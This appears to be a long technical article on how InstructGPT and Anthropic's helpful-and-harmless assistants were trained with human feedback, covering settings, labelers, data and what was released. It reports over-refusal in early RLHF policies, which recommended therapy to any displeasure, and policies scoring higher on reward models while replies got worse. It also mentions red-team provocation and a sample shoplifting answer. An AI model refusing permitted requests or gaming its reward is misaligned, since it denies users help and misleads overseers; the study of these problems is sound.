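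Newer public datasets for training reward models are larger or more detailed. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough (2026)* uses HelpSteer3, in which professional annotators explain their preferences in writing, and Skywork Reward Preference 80K, which covers chat, safety, mathematics and code.

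## InstructGPT in early 2022, its training settings and labeler instructions

OpenAI announced InstructGPT on 27 January 2022 and published the paper in March. OpenAI's earlier language models had summarized posts or answered questions, but InstructGPT was meant to carry out any instruction a customer typed, such as to write a short story, list ideas or pull the course titles out of a table. Ouyang and colleagues trained it from GPT-3 models of three sizes: 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

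The paper's appendix gives most of the training settings and many details about the labelers, but OpenAI released no training code, data or weights. Customers could use models called InstructGPT through OpenAI's paid API, but for most of 2022 the main models on sale were trained with a different method from the one in the paper.

### From demonstrations to PPO

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that contractors wrote to about 13,000 prompts. The answers averaged 38 tokens for prompts written by contractors and 88 for prompts from customers. Including those held back for validation, the answers total about 620,000 tokens.

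Ouyang and colleagues trained the supervised model for 16 passes over the demonstrations. Its loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one pass, the usual sign of overfitting, but further passes kept improving both the scores it got from the reward model and the labelers' ratings. A team that stopped after one pass, as is normal practice, would have ended up with a worse model and no obvious sign of the mistake.

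For the comparisons, labelers first rated each answer from 1 to 7 and marked faults such as invented facts. They then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking implies a comparison for every pair of answers in it. Suppose a labeler ranks four answers A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the reward model currently scores them 1.2, 0.7, 0.9 and −0.4:

| Labeler's choice | Difference in score | Loss |
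|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| A over C | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| A over D | 1.6 | 0.18 |
| B over C | −0.2 | 0.80 |
| B over D | 1.1 | 0.29 |
| C over D | 1.3 | 0.24 |

The loss for the whole ranking is the average, 0.42. The largest part comes from B and C, the only pair the reward model ranks in the wrong order. Because of the averaging, a ranking of nine answers, with 36 pairs, counts no more than a ranking of four.

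Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass. In a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight pairs, so one pass meant training on the same answer eight times. They solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch. This also takes less computation, because the reward model scores each answer once instead of once for every pair. Anyone who copied the ranking method without this detail would probably have run into the same problem.

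The labeling software encouraged labelers to mark similar answers as ties, but the researchers dropped the ties before training. In the 2017 work and in WebGPT, a tie had counted as half a vote for each side.

InstructGPT trained all three policies against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but their training was less stable and they would have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO. A reward model about a thirtieth the size of the largest policy was enough, which helps a team with limited compute.

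The PPO stage follows the 2020 summarization work but uses customers' prompts instead of Reddit posts. The developers can then collect comparisons of the new policy's answers and repeat the process, but most of OpenAI's comparisons were between answers from supervised models. A competitor could therefore have collected most of its comparisons before it had PPO working.

The main text and the appendix give different starting points for two of the models. In the March version's main text, the reward model starts from the supervised model. According to the appendix, the final reward model started from a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had already fine-tuned on nine public language datasets, "mostly for historical reasons". PPO also continues from the supervised model in the main text, but the appendix describes a separate starting model, trained for two passes instead of 16, with 10% web text mixed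 in. Neither discrepancy would have ruined a replication, because the researchers tried several alternatives for both models and found little difference in the results.

### The pretraining term

PPO made GPT-3 worse at some things it could already do. Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax. These scores are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt:

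| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Counting and arithmetic about a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing what happens next (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

PPO-ptx, in the last column, is PPO with an extra term that keeps training the policy to predict ordinary web text. It maximizes

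E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))] + γ E[log π(t)]

Here E means an average, ρ is the supervised model, and t is a passage of web text. The first term is the usual penalized reward. The second, weighted by γ, rises when the policy predicts web text well. In the paper, "InstructGPT" means the PPO-ptx models unless otherwise specified.

The extra term recovered most of the losses in the table, but it helped less when the prompt contained no worked examples. Without them, the score on DROP fell from 27.5 for GPT-3 to 13.1 for PPO, and PPO-ptx raised it only to 15.2. The supervised model scored 15.8, so PPO can't have been the only cause of the drop.

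A stronger KL penalty, which would have been simpler, didn't fully restore the test scores and sharply reduced the reward. The researchers tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the original GPT-3 as the reference, and raised β as high as 2.0, 100 times its normal value. A likely reason is that the KL penalty compares the two models only on answers to customers' prompts, which cover a much narrower range of writing than web text, so it doesn't directly limit how the policy handles a reading test.

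PPO-ptx used eight passages of web text for each answer the policy wrote, or about two million in all, which doubled the training time. With four passages per answer, the policy often got worse at predicting web text as training went on. Early experiments with 32 got better ratings from labelers but took several times as long. OpenAI's January announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), describes the technique as mixing in "a small fraction" of GPT-3's original training data. Two million passages may well be a small fraction of that data, but a reader could easily have concluded that web text played a small part in the PPO stage.

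Outsiders could replace the web text, which came from scraped pages including Common Crawl, a public archive. The published value of γ, 27.8, is harder to reuse. The formula contains the log probability of a whole passage, which might be around −2,000 for a passage of 1,000 tokens. Multiplying that by 27.8 would probably produce a term that far outweighs a reward of 1 or 2. OpenAI's code may have averaged over tokens instead, but the researchers don't specify this, and the terms produced by the two methods differ by a factor of hundreds or more.

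### A small model preferred to a large one

The paper's best-known result is that labelers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In the chart that supports it, labelers compared both models with the 175-billion-parameter supervised model, and the small InstructGPT won more often than GPT-3 did. For the largest InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues also report direct comparisons with GPT-3:

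| 175B InstructGPT compared with | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt chosen to make it follow instructions | 71% |
| 175B supervised model | 73% |

Much of the 85% came from GPT-3 failing to treat prompts as instructions. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote more requests for stories. The added prompt fixed part of this with little effort. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a good one, and they kept the one with the highest reward model score. The 73% is the best estimate of what comparisons and PPO added, because the supervised model had already learned from demonstrations to follow instructions.

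On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, labelers found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although the smallest version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but no less without that request. It did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

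OpenAI tested whether labelers preferred InstructGPT because it had learned their own tastes, an objection also made to the 2020 summarization results. It hired other labelers who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labelers did. OpenAI also split the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. The original labelers' particular tastes therefore explain little of the preference for InstructGPT, though all the labelers came from the same two suppliers.

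The test prompts could also have biased the evaluation, since customers had written them for an early version of InstructGPT. The researchers repeated the evaluation with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 and got similar results.

### Where the prompts came from

The training data consisted of three sets of prompts:

| Training set | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
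| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 |

The labelers invented fewer tasks than the figure of 11,295 suggests. They often wrote one instruction with several example questions and answers, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" with a few sample tweets. The researchers could turn an instruction with five examples into five training prompts, each with a different example left for the model to answer.

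The table lists the number of prompts for the reward model, not the number of comparisons. With 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, 33,207 prompts give between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus ties. The researchers say only that there were about ten times as many pairs as prompts. Even the lowest figure is three times the 64,832 comparisons in the summarization work, though pairs from one ranking overlap and so contain less information than separate comparisons.

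GPT-3 wasn't good at following direct instructions, so few customers typed them. Customers had learned to write prompts as text to be continued. To get names for a baby boy, for example, they would type the start of a numbered list with two names filled in. OpenAI needed direct instructions to train a model to follow them, but customers wouldn't send many until such a model existed, so OpenAI couldn't simply use the prompts it was already receiving.

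OpenAI asked labelers to write the first prompts. Some were tasks of the labeler's own choosing, some were instructions with examples, and others were based on applications to join the API's waiting list. A separate labeler first removed anything from the applications that could identify the applicant. OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT on demonstrations for these prompts and made it available in January 2021. Customers then used it in the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed.

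A rival could have hired people to write prompts, but those prompts would not have come from real customers. The researchers took no more than about 200 prompts from any one organization, and the PPO prompts average about six per customer, which implies roughly 5,200 customers. OpenAI had a year to collect the prompts. It also had a good reason not to publish them, because they were private and could contain personal information. Even the examples in the paper are fictional, modeled on real use.

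The paper does give the mix of requests in the reward model's data, which a rival could have asked hired writers to match:

| Type of request | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Writing new text | 45.6% |
| Open questions | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarization | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Questions about a given text | 2.6% |
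| Extracting information | 1.9% |

The importance of customers' prompts varied by training stage. Nearly 90% of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning came from labelers, so a company without customers could have built something close to that model. Its model would have been much better than those trained on public data. The GPT-3 models that OpenAI fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks, won only 30% and 27% of comparisons with the supervised model, respectively. Ouyang and colleagues call this "slightly worse", which understates the gap. Each of the public-data models had trained on about 900,000 examples, compared with fewer than 13,000 for the supervised model.

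Customers supplied 80% of the prompts for the reward model and all of those for PPO. The model could also follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although both were rare in its training data. *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022), a write-up of a talk Long Ouyang gave for Scale AI, reports that Ouyang suspected the variety of customers' uses was responsible but wasn't sure. If he was right, a rival with hired writers could have matched the mix in the table and still ended up with a model that generalized less well.

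The conference version of the paper, published later in 2022, gives less detail. It refers to "a commercial language model API" without naming OpenAI's, and it doesn't explain why labelers had to write the first prompts. To remove duplicates, the March version describes looking for prompts that began with the same long stretch of text, while the conference version describes looking for prompts contained entirely within another.

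### The settings in the appendix

The learning rates and batch sizes varied with the size of the policy:

| Setting | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, learning rate | 0.00000965 | 0.00000965 | 0.00000503 |
| Supervised model, batch size | 32 | 32 | 8 |
| Starting model for PPO, learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.0000104 | 0.00000245 |
| Starting model for PPO, batch size | 32 | 32 | 8 |
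| Value model, learning rate | 0.000009 | 0.000009 | 0.000005 |

The single reward model made one pass over its data with a learning rate of 0.000009 and 64 prompts per batch, which could mean as many as 2,304 pairs. The remaining PPO settings were the same for all three sizes:

| PPO setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Episodes | 256,000 |
| Batch size | 512 |
| Minibatch size | 64 |
| Passes per batch | 1 |
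| β (KL penalty) | 0.02 |
| γ (pretraining term) | 27.8 |
| Clipping limit | 0.2 |
| Sampling temperature | 1 |

By these figures, the policy trained on 500 batches and answered each prompt about eight times. The appendix also gives details that earlier papers left out. For example, the final weights are a running average of the weights during training, and prompts and answers could each be up to about 1,000 tokens long.

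The paper does not state the policy's learning rate. The researchers tried values from 0.00000255 to 0.0000255 for the two smaller sizes, but limited compute meant they tried only 0.00000255 and 0.00000374 for the largest. They kept the models that labelers rated highest, but the appendix shows the outcome only as a chart. The choice of rate matters because, without the pretraining term, every run above 0.00000805 diverged. A team with the chart could still have found a good setting in a few runs.

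The researchers also describe how sensitive the results were to several settings. Changing the reward model's learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but a second pass over its data clearly damaged it. Labelers gave poor ratings to policies trained with a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. A batch size of 512 did better than smaller or larger ones. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, training beyond 256,000 episodes didn't help, and doubling the number slightly lowered its scores on the reading tests.

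The InstructGPT paper's large table of automatic results contains an obvious mistake. The rows for summaries of news articles and summaries of Reddit posts match in all twelve figures. One row is presumably a copy of the other, so anyone reproducing the work lacks a usable published score for at least one of the two tests.

Ouyang and colleagues answered yes when the NeurIPS checklist asked whether they had specified all the training details. That answer is mostly accurate, except for the policy's learning rate and the meaning of γ, and the appendix is more complete than anything OpenAI had previously published about RLHF for language models. They answered no to the question about computing resources. They give the total training compute but not the type or number of processors, so a reader couldn't tell how OpenAI fit a 175-billion-parameter policy and its companion models into memory.

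### About 40 contractors

OpenAI hired its labelers through Upwork and Scale AI. It kept the team small so that the researchers could talk to them often. Customers' prompts sometimes touched on sensitive subjects, so candidates took a screening test in four parts:

- They flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political content, and the researchers checked how often they agreed.
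- They ranked several models' answers to customers' prompts, which the researchers had also ranked.
- They wrote answers to sensitive prompts that needed tact, and the researchers graded these from 1 to 7.
- They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and an average grade of 6 for the written answers, but made the final choice by judgment. It included the fourth part because it wanted a team that could recognize offensive material about many groups, and the law prevented it from hiring by demographic criteria. A rival could have copied this procedure from the description, but would have had to write its own test questions and decide the right answers itself.

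It's unclear how much the test achieved. The labelers who passed it agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The extra labelers OpenAI hired to check the results came from the same suppliers and took no test, but agreed 77.3% of the time. The test was designed to find people who handle sensitive material well, which agreement on ordinary prompts doesn't measure. But a company that only wanted consistent rankings could perhaps have skipped the test.

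Nineteen labelers answered an anonymous survey. The largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. About 90% agreed that the pay was fair, but OpenAI didn't publish the hourly rate or the total it spent.

To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most of the comparisons. Labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a colleague must have disagreed with many of the individual labels. The reward model learned from them anyway, which is encouraging for anyone on a smaller budget. But with single labels, readers can't tell which prompts divide people. Ouyang and colleagues point out that in those cases a single model may not suit everyone, and the average labeler's preference may not be the right one to follow.

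### Instructions for testing, but not for training

OpenAI published two sets of labeler instructions, but neither is the set that labelers followed when they produced the training data. The paper includes a long excerpt from the instructions for the final comparisons of answers to customers' prompts, and the full instructions for a test of toxic language.

The instructions for the final evaluations define what makes an answer helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer follows the user's intention, even when the question is badly worded. A truthful answer doesn't invent facts or go along with a false premise. For example, if someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should point out that she didn't. A harmless answer avoids abuse, bad real-world advice and promoting illegal activity.

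When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, helpfulness usually came second. Labelers were to prefer the more helpful answer only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medicine, law or a loan application. In borderline cases, they were to consider which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

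The order was reversed for the training data. According to the appendix, labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. In one of the paper's samples, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and InstructGPT suggests targeting a less closely watched part of the store and switching bar codes. The researchers attribute answers like this to the priority on helpfulness.

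Anyone who trained a model on labels collected with the published instructions would therefore have built a more cautious model than InstructGPT rather than a reproduction of it. That model might have been an improvement, but it might also have refused harmless requests, a risk the researchers raise when they discuss teaching models to refuse.

The training instructions probably differed in other ways too, because OpenAI kept revising them. InstructGPT tends to hedge. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it first answers that nobody can predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the hedging comes partly from an instruction to reward epistemic humility (honesty about uncertainty), which does not appear in the printed excerpt.

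The toxicity instructions give two different scales for rating how naturally a sentence continues, first 0 to 2 and then 1 to 7. A later example gives a plausible continuation a score of 2, which fits only the first scale. Labelers at OpenAI could ask about this in the team's chat room, but an outside team would have had to guess.

Lambert (2023), who wrote the RLHF textbook, acknowledges that his short guide *Comparison Labeling Instructions* draws partly on the public instructions for the final evaluations. He asks labelers to compare two chatbot answers on a scale from 1 to 8 and choose whichever they personally find more helpful. The guide has no rules about truth or harm, so it is closer to what OpenAI described for its training data than to the evaluation instructions.

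### What the repository contained

The README of the paper's GitHub repository (OpenAI, *InstructGPT*, 2022) lists a model card, samples of GPT-3's and InstructGPT's output on public tests, and links to the two instruction documents on Google Docs. It lists no code, prompts, demonstrations, rankings or weights. The whole repository is about one megabyte, and the weights of the smallest InstructGPT alone would take up 2,600 times as much at two bytes per parameter.

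On the conference checklist, Ouyang and colleagues answered no when asked whether they had included the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce their main results. OpenAI had disclosed much more for the summarization work, releasing comparisons and three working models. Other researchers could only rebuild InstructGPT. They could not rerun the work, and they could not reimplement it in the strict sense because there was no published data to run new code on.

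The output samples helped somewhat, because a team could have compared its own model's answers with InstructGPT's on the same public questions. But those questions were mostly reading tests, translation and summarization, while customers mainly wanted new writing and ideas.

### The models OpenAI sold

Anyone with an API account could also check a reproduction by sending the same prompts to OpenAI's model and their own. OpenAI presented InstructGPT in January as the new default on the API and described its training as RLHF with PPO. But it said in a footnote that the API versions used the same human feedback with a "similar but slightly different training method", which it promised to describe in a later publication.

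OpenAI named the method, FeedME, in a list of its models for researchers that appeared around the time of ChatGPT's release and is no longer online. FeedME meant supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. OpenAI had used it for text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, the largest instruction-following models on the API for most of 2022. Only text-davinci-003, released in late November, had been trained with PPO against a reward model.

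"Slightly different" was therefore a considerable understatement. FeedME uses no PPO or KL penalty and needs no reward model. It trains only on the best outputs, whereas a ranking also contains information about the bad ones. FeedME's results may still have depended partly on RLHF, because the list doesn't specify how OpenAI had trained the models that wrote the outputs. If a PPO policy wrote some of them, the FeedME models learned to imitate that policy.

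text-davinci-002 differed from the paper in its base model as well. It was built on GPT-3.5, a name that OpenAI hadn't made public before the list appeared. Researchers who had used text-davinci-002 during 2022 to study the effects of RLHF on GPT-3 had been studying a model with a different base and no reinforcement learning.

The mistake was easy to make because on 18 November 2022, Andresen explained the paper's method and then invited readers to experiment with "the models themselves" in the Playground. She also quoted Ouyang as saying that his team still used supervised learning but not as its main tool, which may have been true of the research but was not true of the product.

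For a competitor, FeedME would have been more useful to know about than many of the PPO settings. Labelers already rated every answer from 1 to 7 before ranking them, so FeedME needed no extra labeling, and any team that could fine-tune on demonstrations could have added the top-rated answers to them. OpenAI had sold models made this way for most of a year. It is hard to tell from the API how much PPO would have improved them. OpenAI warned in the same list that models trained by the same method might have used different data, so the difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 could have come from the data as well as from PPO.

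## Anthropic's helpful and harmless papers of 2021 and 2022

OpenAI did not release the customer prompts or the rankings it used to train InstructGPT. In April 2022, a month after the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic described a similar assistant and published most of the comparisons used to train it, but not the training code or model weights. Anthropic's labelers had produced the comparisons by chatting with a language model about whatever they liked, and no other public dataset came as close to the data a company would need to train a chatbot like ChatGPT.

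### An assistant made from a prompt

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, first created an assistant by placing 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before each user's message to a base model. The assistant in these conversations gave polite, helpful and accurate answers, and the base models usually continued in the same way. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations ad hoc, before they had any tests to tune them against. The assistant did not refuse a harmful request in any of the 14, but the models often avoided harmful behavior anyway.

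The paper links to the full prompt and to the labelers' instructions, so anyone with a large base model could try the assistant immediately. The full prompt has 4,600 words, but a single example conversation worked nearly as well. When labelers compared the two prompts on the 52-billion-parameter model, they preferred the shorter one 47% of the time. The base model was harder to reproduce because, by the paper's figures, training it took about 1,390 petaflop/s-days, more than a third of the compute used for GPT-3.

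A long prompt fills part of the text that the model can read at once, and processing it for every reply costs computation. Askell and colleagues therefore trained the model to behave as if the prompt were there, a technique they call context distillation. It minimizes

KL(p₀(X|C) ‖ p(X))

where C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p is the model in training, which doesn't see the prompt. The researchers ran the 52-billion-parameter model, with the prompt, over a mixture of web text and questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. At each position they stored the 50 likeliest next tokens and their probabilities. They then trained models of every size to give the same probabilities without the prompt.

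Fine-tuning on the 14 conversations would have been simpler, but it has a different effect. Suppose the prompt is the list of numbers from 1 to 63. A model given this prompt predicts 64 next, and context distillation preserves that prediction. A model fine-tuned on the list learns to predict text that counts up from 1. Distillation slightly reduced quality, since labelers chose the distilled model over the prompted one 46% of the time.

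Anthropic's later RLHF models all started from context-distilled models, and no labeler wrote demonstrations for them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's labelers had written answers to about 13,000 prompts. A team copying Anthropic could have skipped that step, which was one of the more expensive parts of OpenAI's method.

### Pretraining the reward model on upvotes

Comparisons are also expensive, but people rank a lot of text online for free. Askell and colleagues trained their reward models on millions of these public judgments before fine-tuning them on smaller datasets:

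| Source | Better and worse text | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | Two answers to one question, ranked by votes | 5.8 million |
| Reddit | Two threads that differ only in the last comment, ranked by votes | 1.1 million |
| Wikipedia | A section after and before an editor removed suspected vandalism | 1.4 million |

A Stack Exchange answer's score was log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted it. An accepted answer with 7 upvotes and an unaccepted one with 20 both score 4, so they would never form a pair.

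The researchers replaced each ranked pair of answers in the pretraining data with two new pairs. If answer A had ranked above answer B, then A labelled "good" ranked above A labelled "bad" in one new pair, and B labelled "bad" ranked above B labelled "good" in the other. Compared with pretraining on the original rankings, this raised accuracy on later tasks by an average of 5 percentage points when the reward model had 500 comparisons to learn from, and by 2 points when it had 5,000.

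They attribute this to the reward model having to unlearn one ranking before it can learn another. They tested this with an invented ranking of 676 symbols. The more they scrambled the ranking used for pretraining, the more slowly the model learned the true one, and past a certain point it did worse than a model with no pretraining. The good-or-bad version did about as well as a moderately scrambled ranking, so it is a safe choice when the final task is unlike Stack Exchange.

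Two other details would have been hard to guess. The researchers also trained the reward model to predict the words of the better text. Without this, the pretraining usually did more harm than good. They marked the end of each text with a special token and read the score there, which made it clear that the text was complete.

Outsiders could have repeated this stage more easily than any other part of Anthropic's work, because all three sources were public and the paper gives the batch size (512 pairs), the text length (1,024 tokens) and the number of passes (one). With 500 comparisons, pretraining helped only models larger than about a billion parameters, and with 5,000 it helped less. Pretraining was therefore most valuable to a team with a large base model and little money for labelers.

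### Two replies at every turn

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected the comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* during conversations. A labeler typed a message, read two replies and picked one, and the conversation continued from that reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

Labelers chose between model replies in two separate tasks. For the helpful data, they asked for help with anything that involved only text, and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmless data, they tried to provoke the model into helping with something like a bank robbery or using toxic language, a practice called red teaming, and chose the more harmful reply. The reward model learned to give that reply a lower score. Labelers also marked how strongly they preferred a reply, and the researchers dropped the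 weakest preferences and counted the rest equally.

The replies came from three kinds of model:

| Source of the replies | Helpful comparisons | Harmless comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-n, usually with n = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

Most of the labelers lived in the United States and worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Early on, about 20 people produced about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues kept labelers whose conversations were varied and sophisticated, expecting that people who wrote well would also judge well. They didn't select labelers for agreeing with the researchers' own choices, and measured that agreement only afterward. They left "helpful" and "harmful" largely undefined, but told labelers that "lying isn't helpful". OpenAI gave its InstructGPT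 labelers much more detailed instructions.

PPO needs prompts as well as a reward model. Anthropic took 137,000 prompts from its comparisons and generated another 369,000 by showing a large language model about ten good examples and asking for more. The policy learned about equally fast from both sets. A company with no customers could have used the same method, although prompts modeled on labelers' questions might not have covered what real users would ask.

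Labelers preferred the final model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the writers had also written the prompts, many of which were easy. The training also improved the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models on almost every standard language test, without the web text that OpenAI had mixed into PPO to preserve InstructGPT's performance, but it made smaller models worse. A team that tried the method on a small model first would have seen scores fall and might have given up on it, even though it worked well on larger models.

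### Why the model kept recommending therapy

A model can be harmless by refusing to help with anything, so helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. Bai and colleagues measured this conflict by training reward models on only one kind of comparison. Reward models trained only on helpful data did much worse than chance (50%) on harmless pairs, and vice versa. Each model had therefore learned preferences that were often the reverse of what the other task needed.

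Large reward models could learn both helpfulness and harmlessness from a mixture of the two kinds of comparisons. Harmless comparisons were the minority, so the researchers tried giving them more weight. Multiplying their weight by ten lowered accuracy on helpful pairs by 7.4 points for the smallest reward model, which had 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5 points for the largest.

Many early RLHF policies gave the same exaggerated replies to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. PPO had pushed harmlessness too far while helpfulness still had room to improve. A reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and it is much easier for a policy to learn than being useful.

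The data collection made this worse. Red-team conversations continued from the more harmful reply so that the researchers could explore the model's weaknesses. As a result, the model could learn little from the turns after the first about how to respond really well to a harmful request, for example by explaining the danger and trying to talk the user out of it. Bai and colleagues call a model that can do this a "hostage negotiator". They partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during PPO, and they advise others to have labelers choose the better reply.

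In each of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, the preferred reply is only the less harmful of the two, and both may be bad. A team that treated the preferred replies as demonstrations could have taught its model to give harmful answers.

A rival company could also have avoided some harm without collecting harmlessness comparisons, by screening out harmful requests before they reached the assistant. Bai and colleagues tried to detect such requests from the language model's internal activations, using the helpful data as the standard for normal requests. With only ten harmful examples, the detector built on their largest model scored 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

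### Fresh comparisons every week

A reward model is least reliable on very good replies, because its training data contains few of them. Bai and colleagues therefore trained the best policy they could and had labelers chat with it. They added the resulting comparisons to the old ones, then trained a new reward model and a new policy. They repeated this cycle about once a week for five weeks.

The researchers call this online training, but it is closer to the batches OpenAI adopted in 2020 than to the 2019 system, in which labelers worked while PPO was running. Each round trained new models instead of updating the existing ones. RLHF also tends to make a policy's replies less varied, so they gave labelers several versions of the policy at once.

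The replies improved, which made them harder to judge. The final reward model predicted labelers' choices 74% of the time for replies from the context-distilled model, 70% for best-of-n replies and 67% for replies from the weekly RLHF models.

The online model had more data and better settings than the earlier ones, so testing it against them wouldn't have shown whether fresh comparisons helped. Bai and colleagues therefore trained two helpful-only policies with identical settings. One used 44,000 comparisons of the context-distilled model's replies, and the other used 44,000 split equally among the three sources in the table above. Labelers clearly preferred the second policy.

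This is good evidence that comparisons between better replies are more useful. It is weaker evidence for the weekly schedule, because a third of the second policy's data came from best-of-n, which needs no PPO. The labelers had probably also improved by the time they judged the later models. In a rough comparison, the final online models did about as well as best-of-64 or better. WebGPT's PPO model had clearly lost to best-of-64, so PPO may have needed repeated rounds to catch up.

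The reward model's scores overstated the improvement that labelers saw. Much of the gap arose because the labelers' tests produced conversations unlike the ones in training. The policy had been trained to write one reply at the end of a conversation that another model had conducted, but in the tests the models being compared wrote every reply.

### Reward and the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues found that during much of PPO training, the reward rose almost linearly with √KL, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Doubling the improvement in reward therefore takes about four times the divergence.

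For example, suppose the starting model gives two replies equally often, and one scores 1 and the other 0. The average reward is then 0.5.

| Probability of the better reply | Gain in reward | KL (nats) | √KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.082 | 0.29 |

The reward changes in proportion to the shift in probability. For small shifts, the KL divergence changes with the square of the shift:

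KL ≈ ½ × sum of (change in probability)² / (original probability)

Dividing by the original probability gives more weight to shifts toward rare replies. Both increases and decreases in probability add to the divergence, so it is smallest at the starting policy and grows slowly at first. The reward has no minimum there, because nobody had yet trained the model to maximize it.

This argument holds only for small changes, and Bai and colleagues conclude from the straight lines that most of RLHF takes place in that range. Because the lines for different model sizes looked roughly parallel, they also suggest that a team could train a small policy, measure the slope, and combine it with a large policy's score before training to estimate how the large one would do. They didn't test this conjecture.

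The rule predicts the reward model's score, which can rise while replies get worse. To detect this without paying labelers, the researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its replies with both. The two scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training scored the replies too highly. Larger reward models were less prone to this. The test could not detect mistakes that both reward models shared. Anyone could have repeated it with the published data.

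### Settings given as multiples of an unpublished number

Bai and colleagues list most of their PPO settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | 0.01 times the rate used for the base model |
| β (KL penalty) | 0.001 |
| Clipping limit | 0.2 |
| Passes per batch | 1 for most models, 4 for the online ones |
| Longest reply | 128 tokens |
| Reward model learning rate | 0.01 times the rate used for the base model |
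| Passes over the comparisons | 1 |

The learning rates are less informative than they look, because the paper refers readers to an appendix of the 2021 paper for the base model's settings, and that appendix gives no learning rate. It describes the training only as substantially similar to GPT-3's. OpenAI had published GPT-3's learning rates, so a careful reader could have made a reasonable guess. The list also omits PPO's batch size.

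The KL penalty is one-twentieth of InstructGPT's. The policy's divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty reduced the reward by less than 0.1, and Bai and colleagues suspect it was unnecessary. More passes per batch tended to make training more stable. Bai and colleagues had little experience with reinforcement learning on large models, tried only a basic range of settings and had to stop some runs early when they became unstable. A rival would therefore have had reason to treat these values as a starting point for its own search.

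The paper also gives a formula for the accuracy of a reward model trained on helpful data:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the comparisons adds about 1 percentage point and doubling the model's size adds about half a point. With 10,000 comparisons instead of 80,000, a team would have lost about 3 points.

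### What Anthropic released and why

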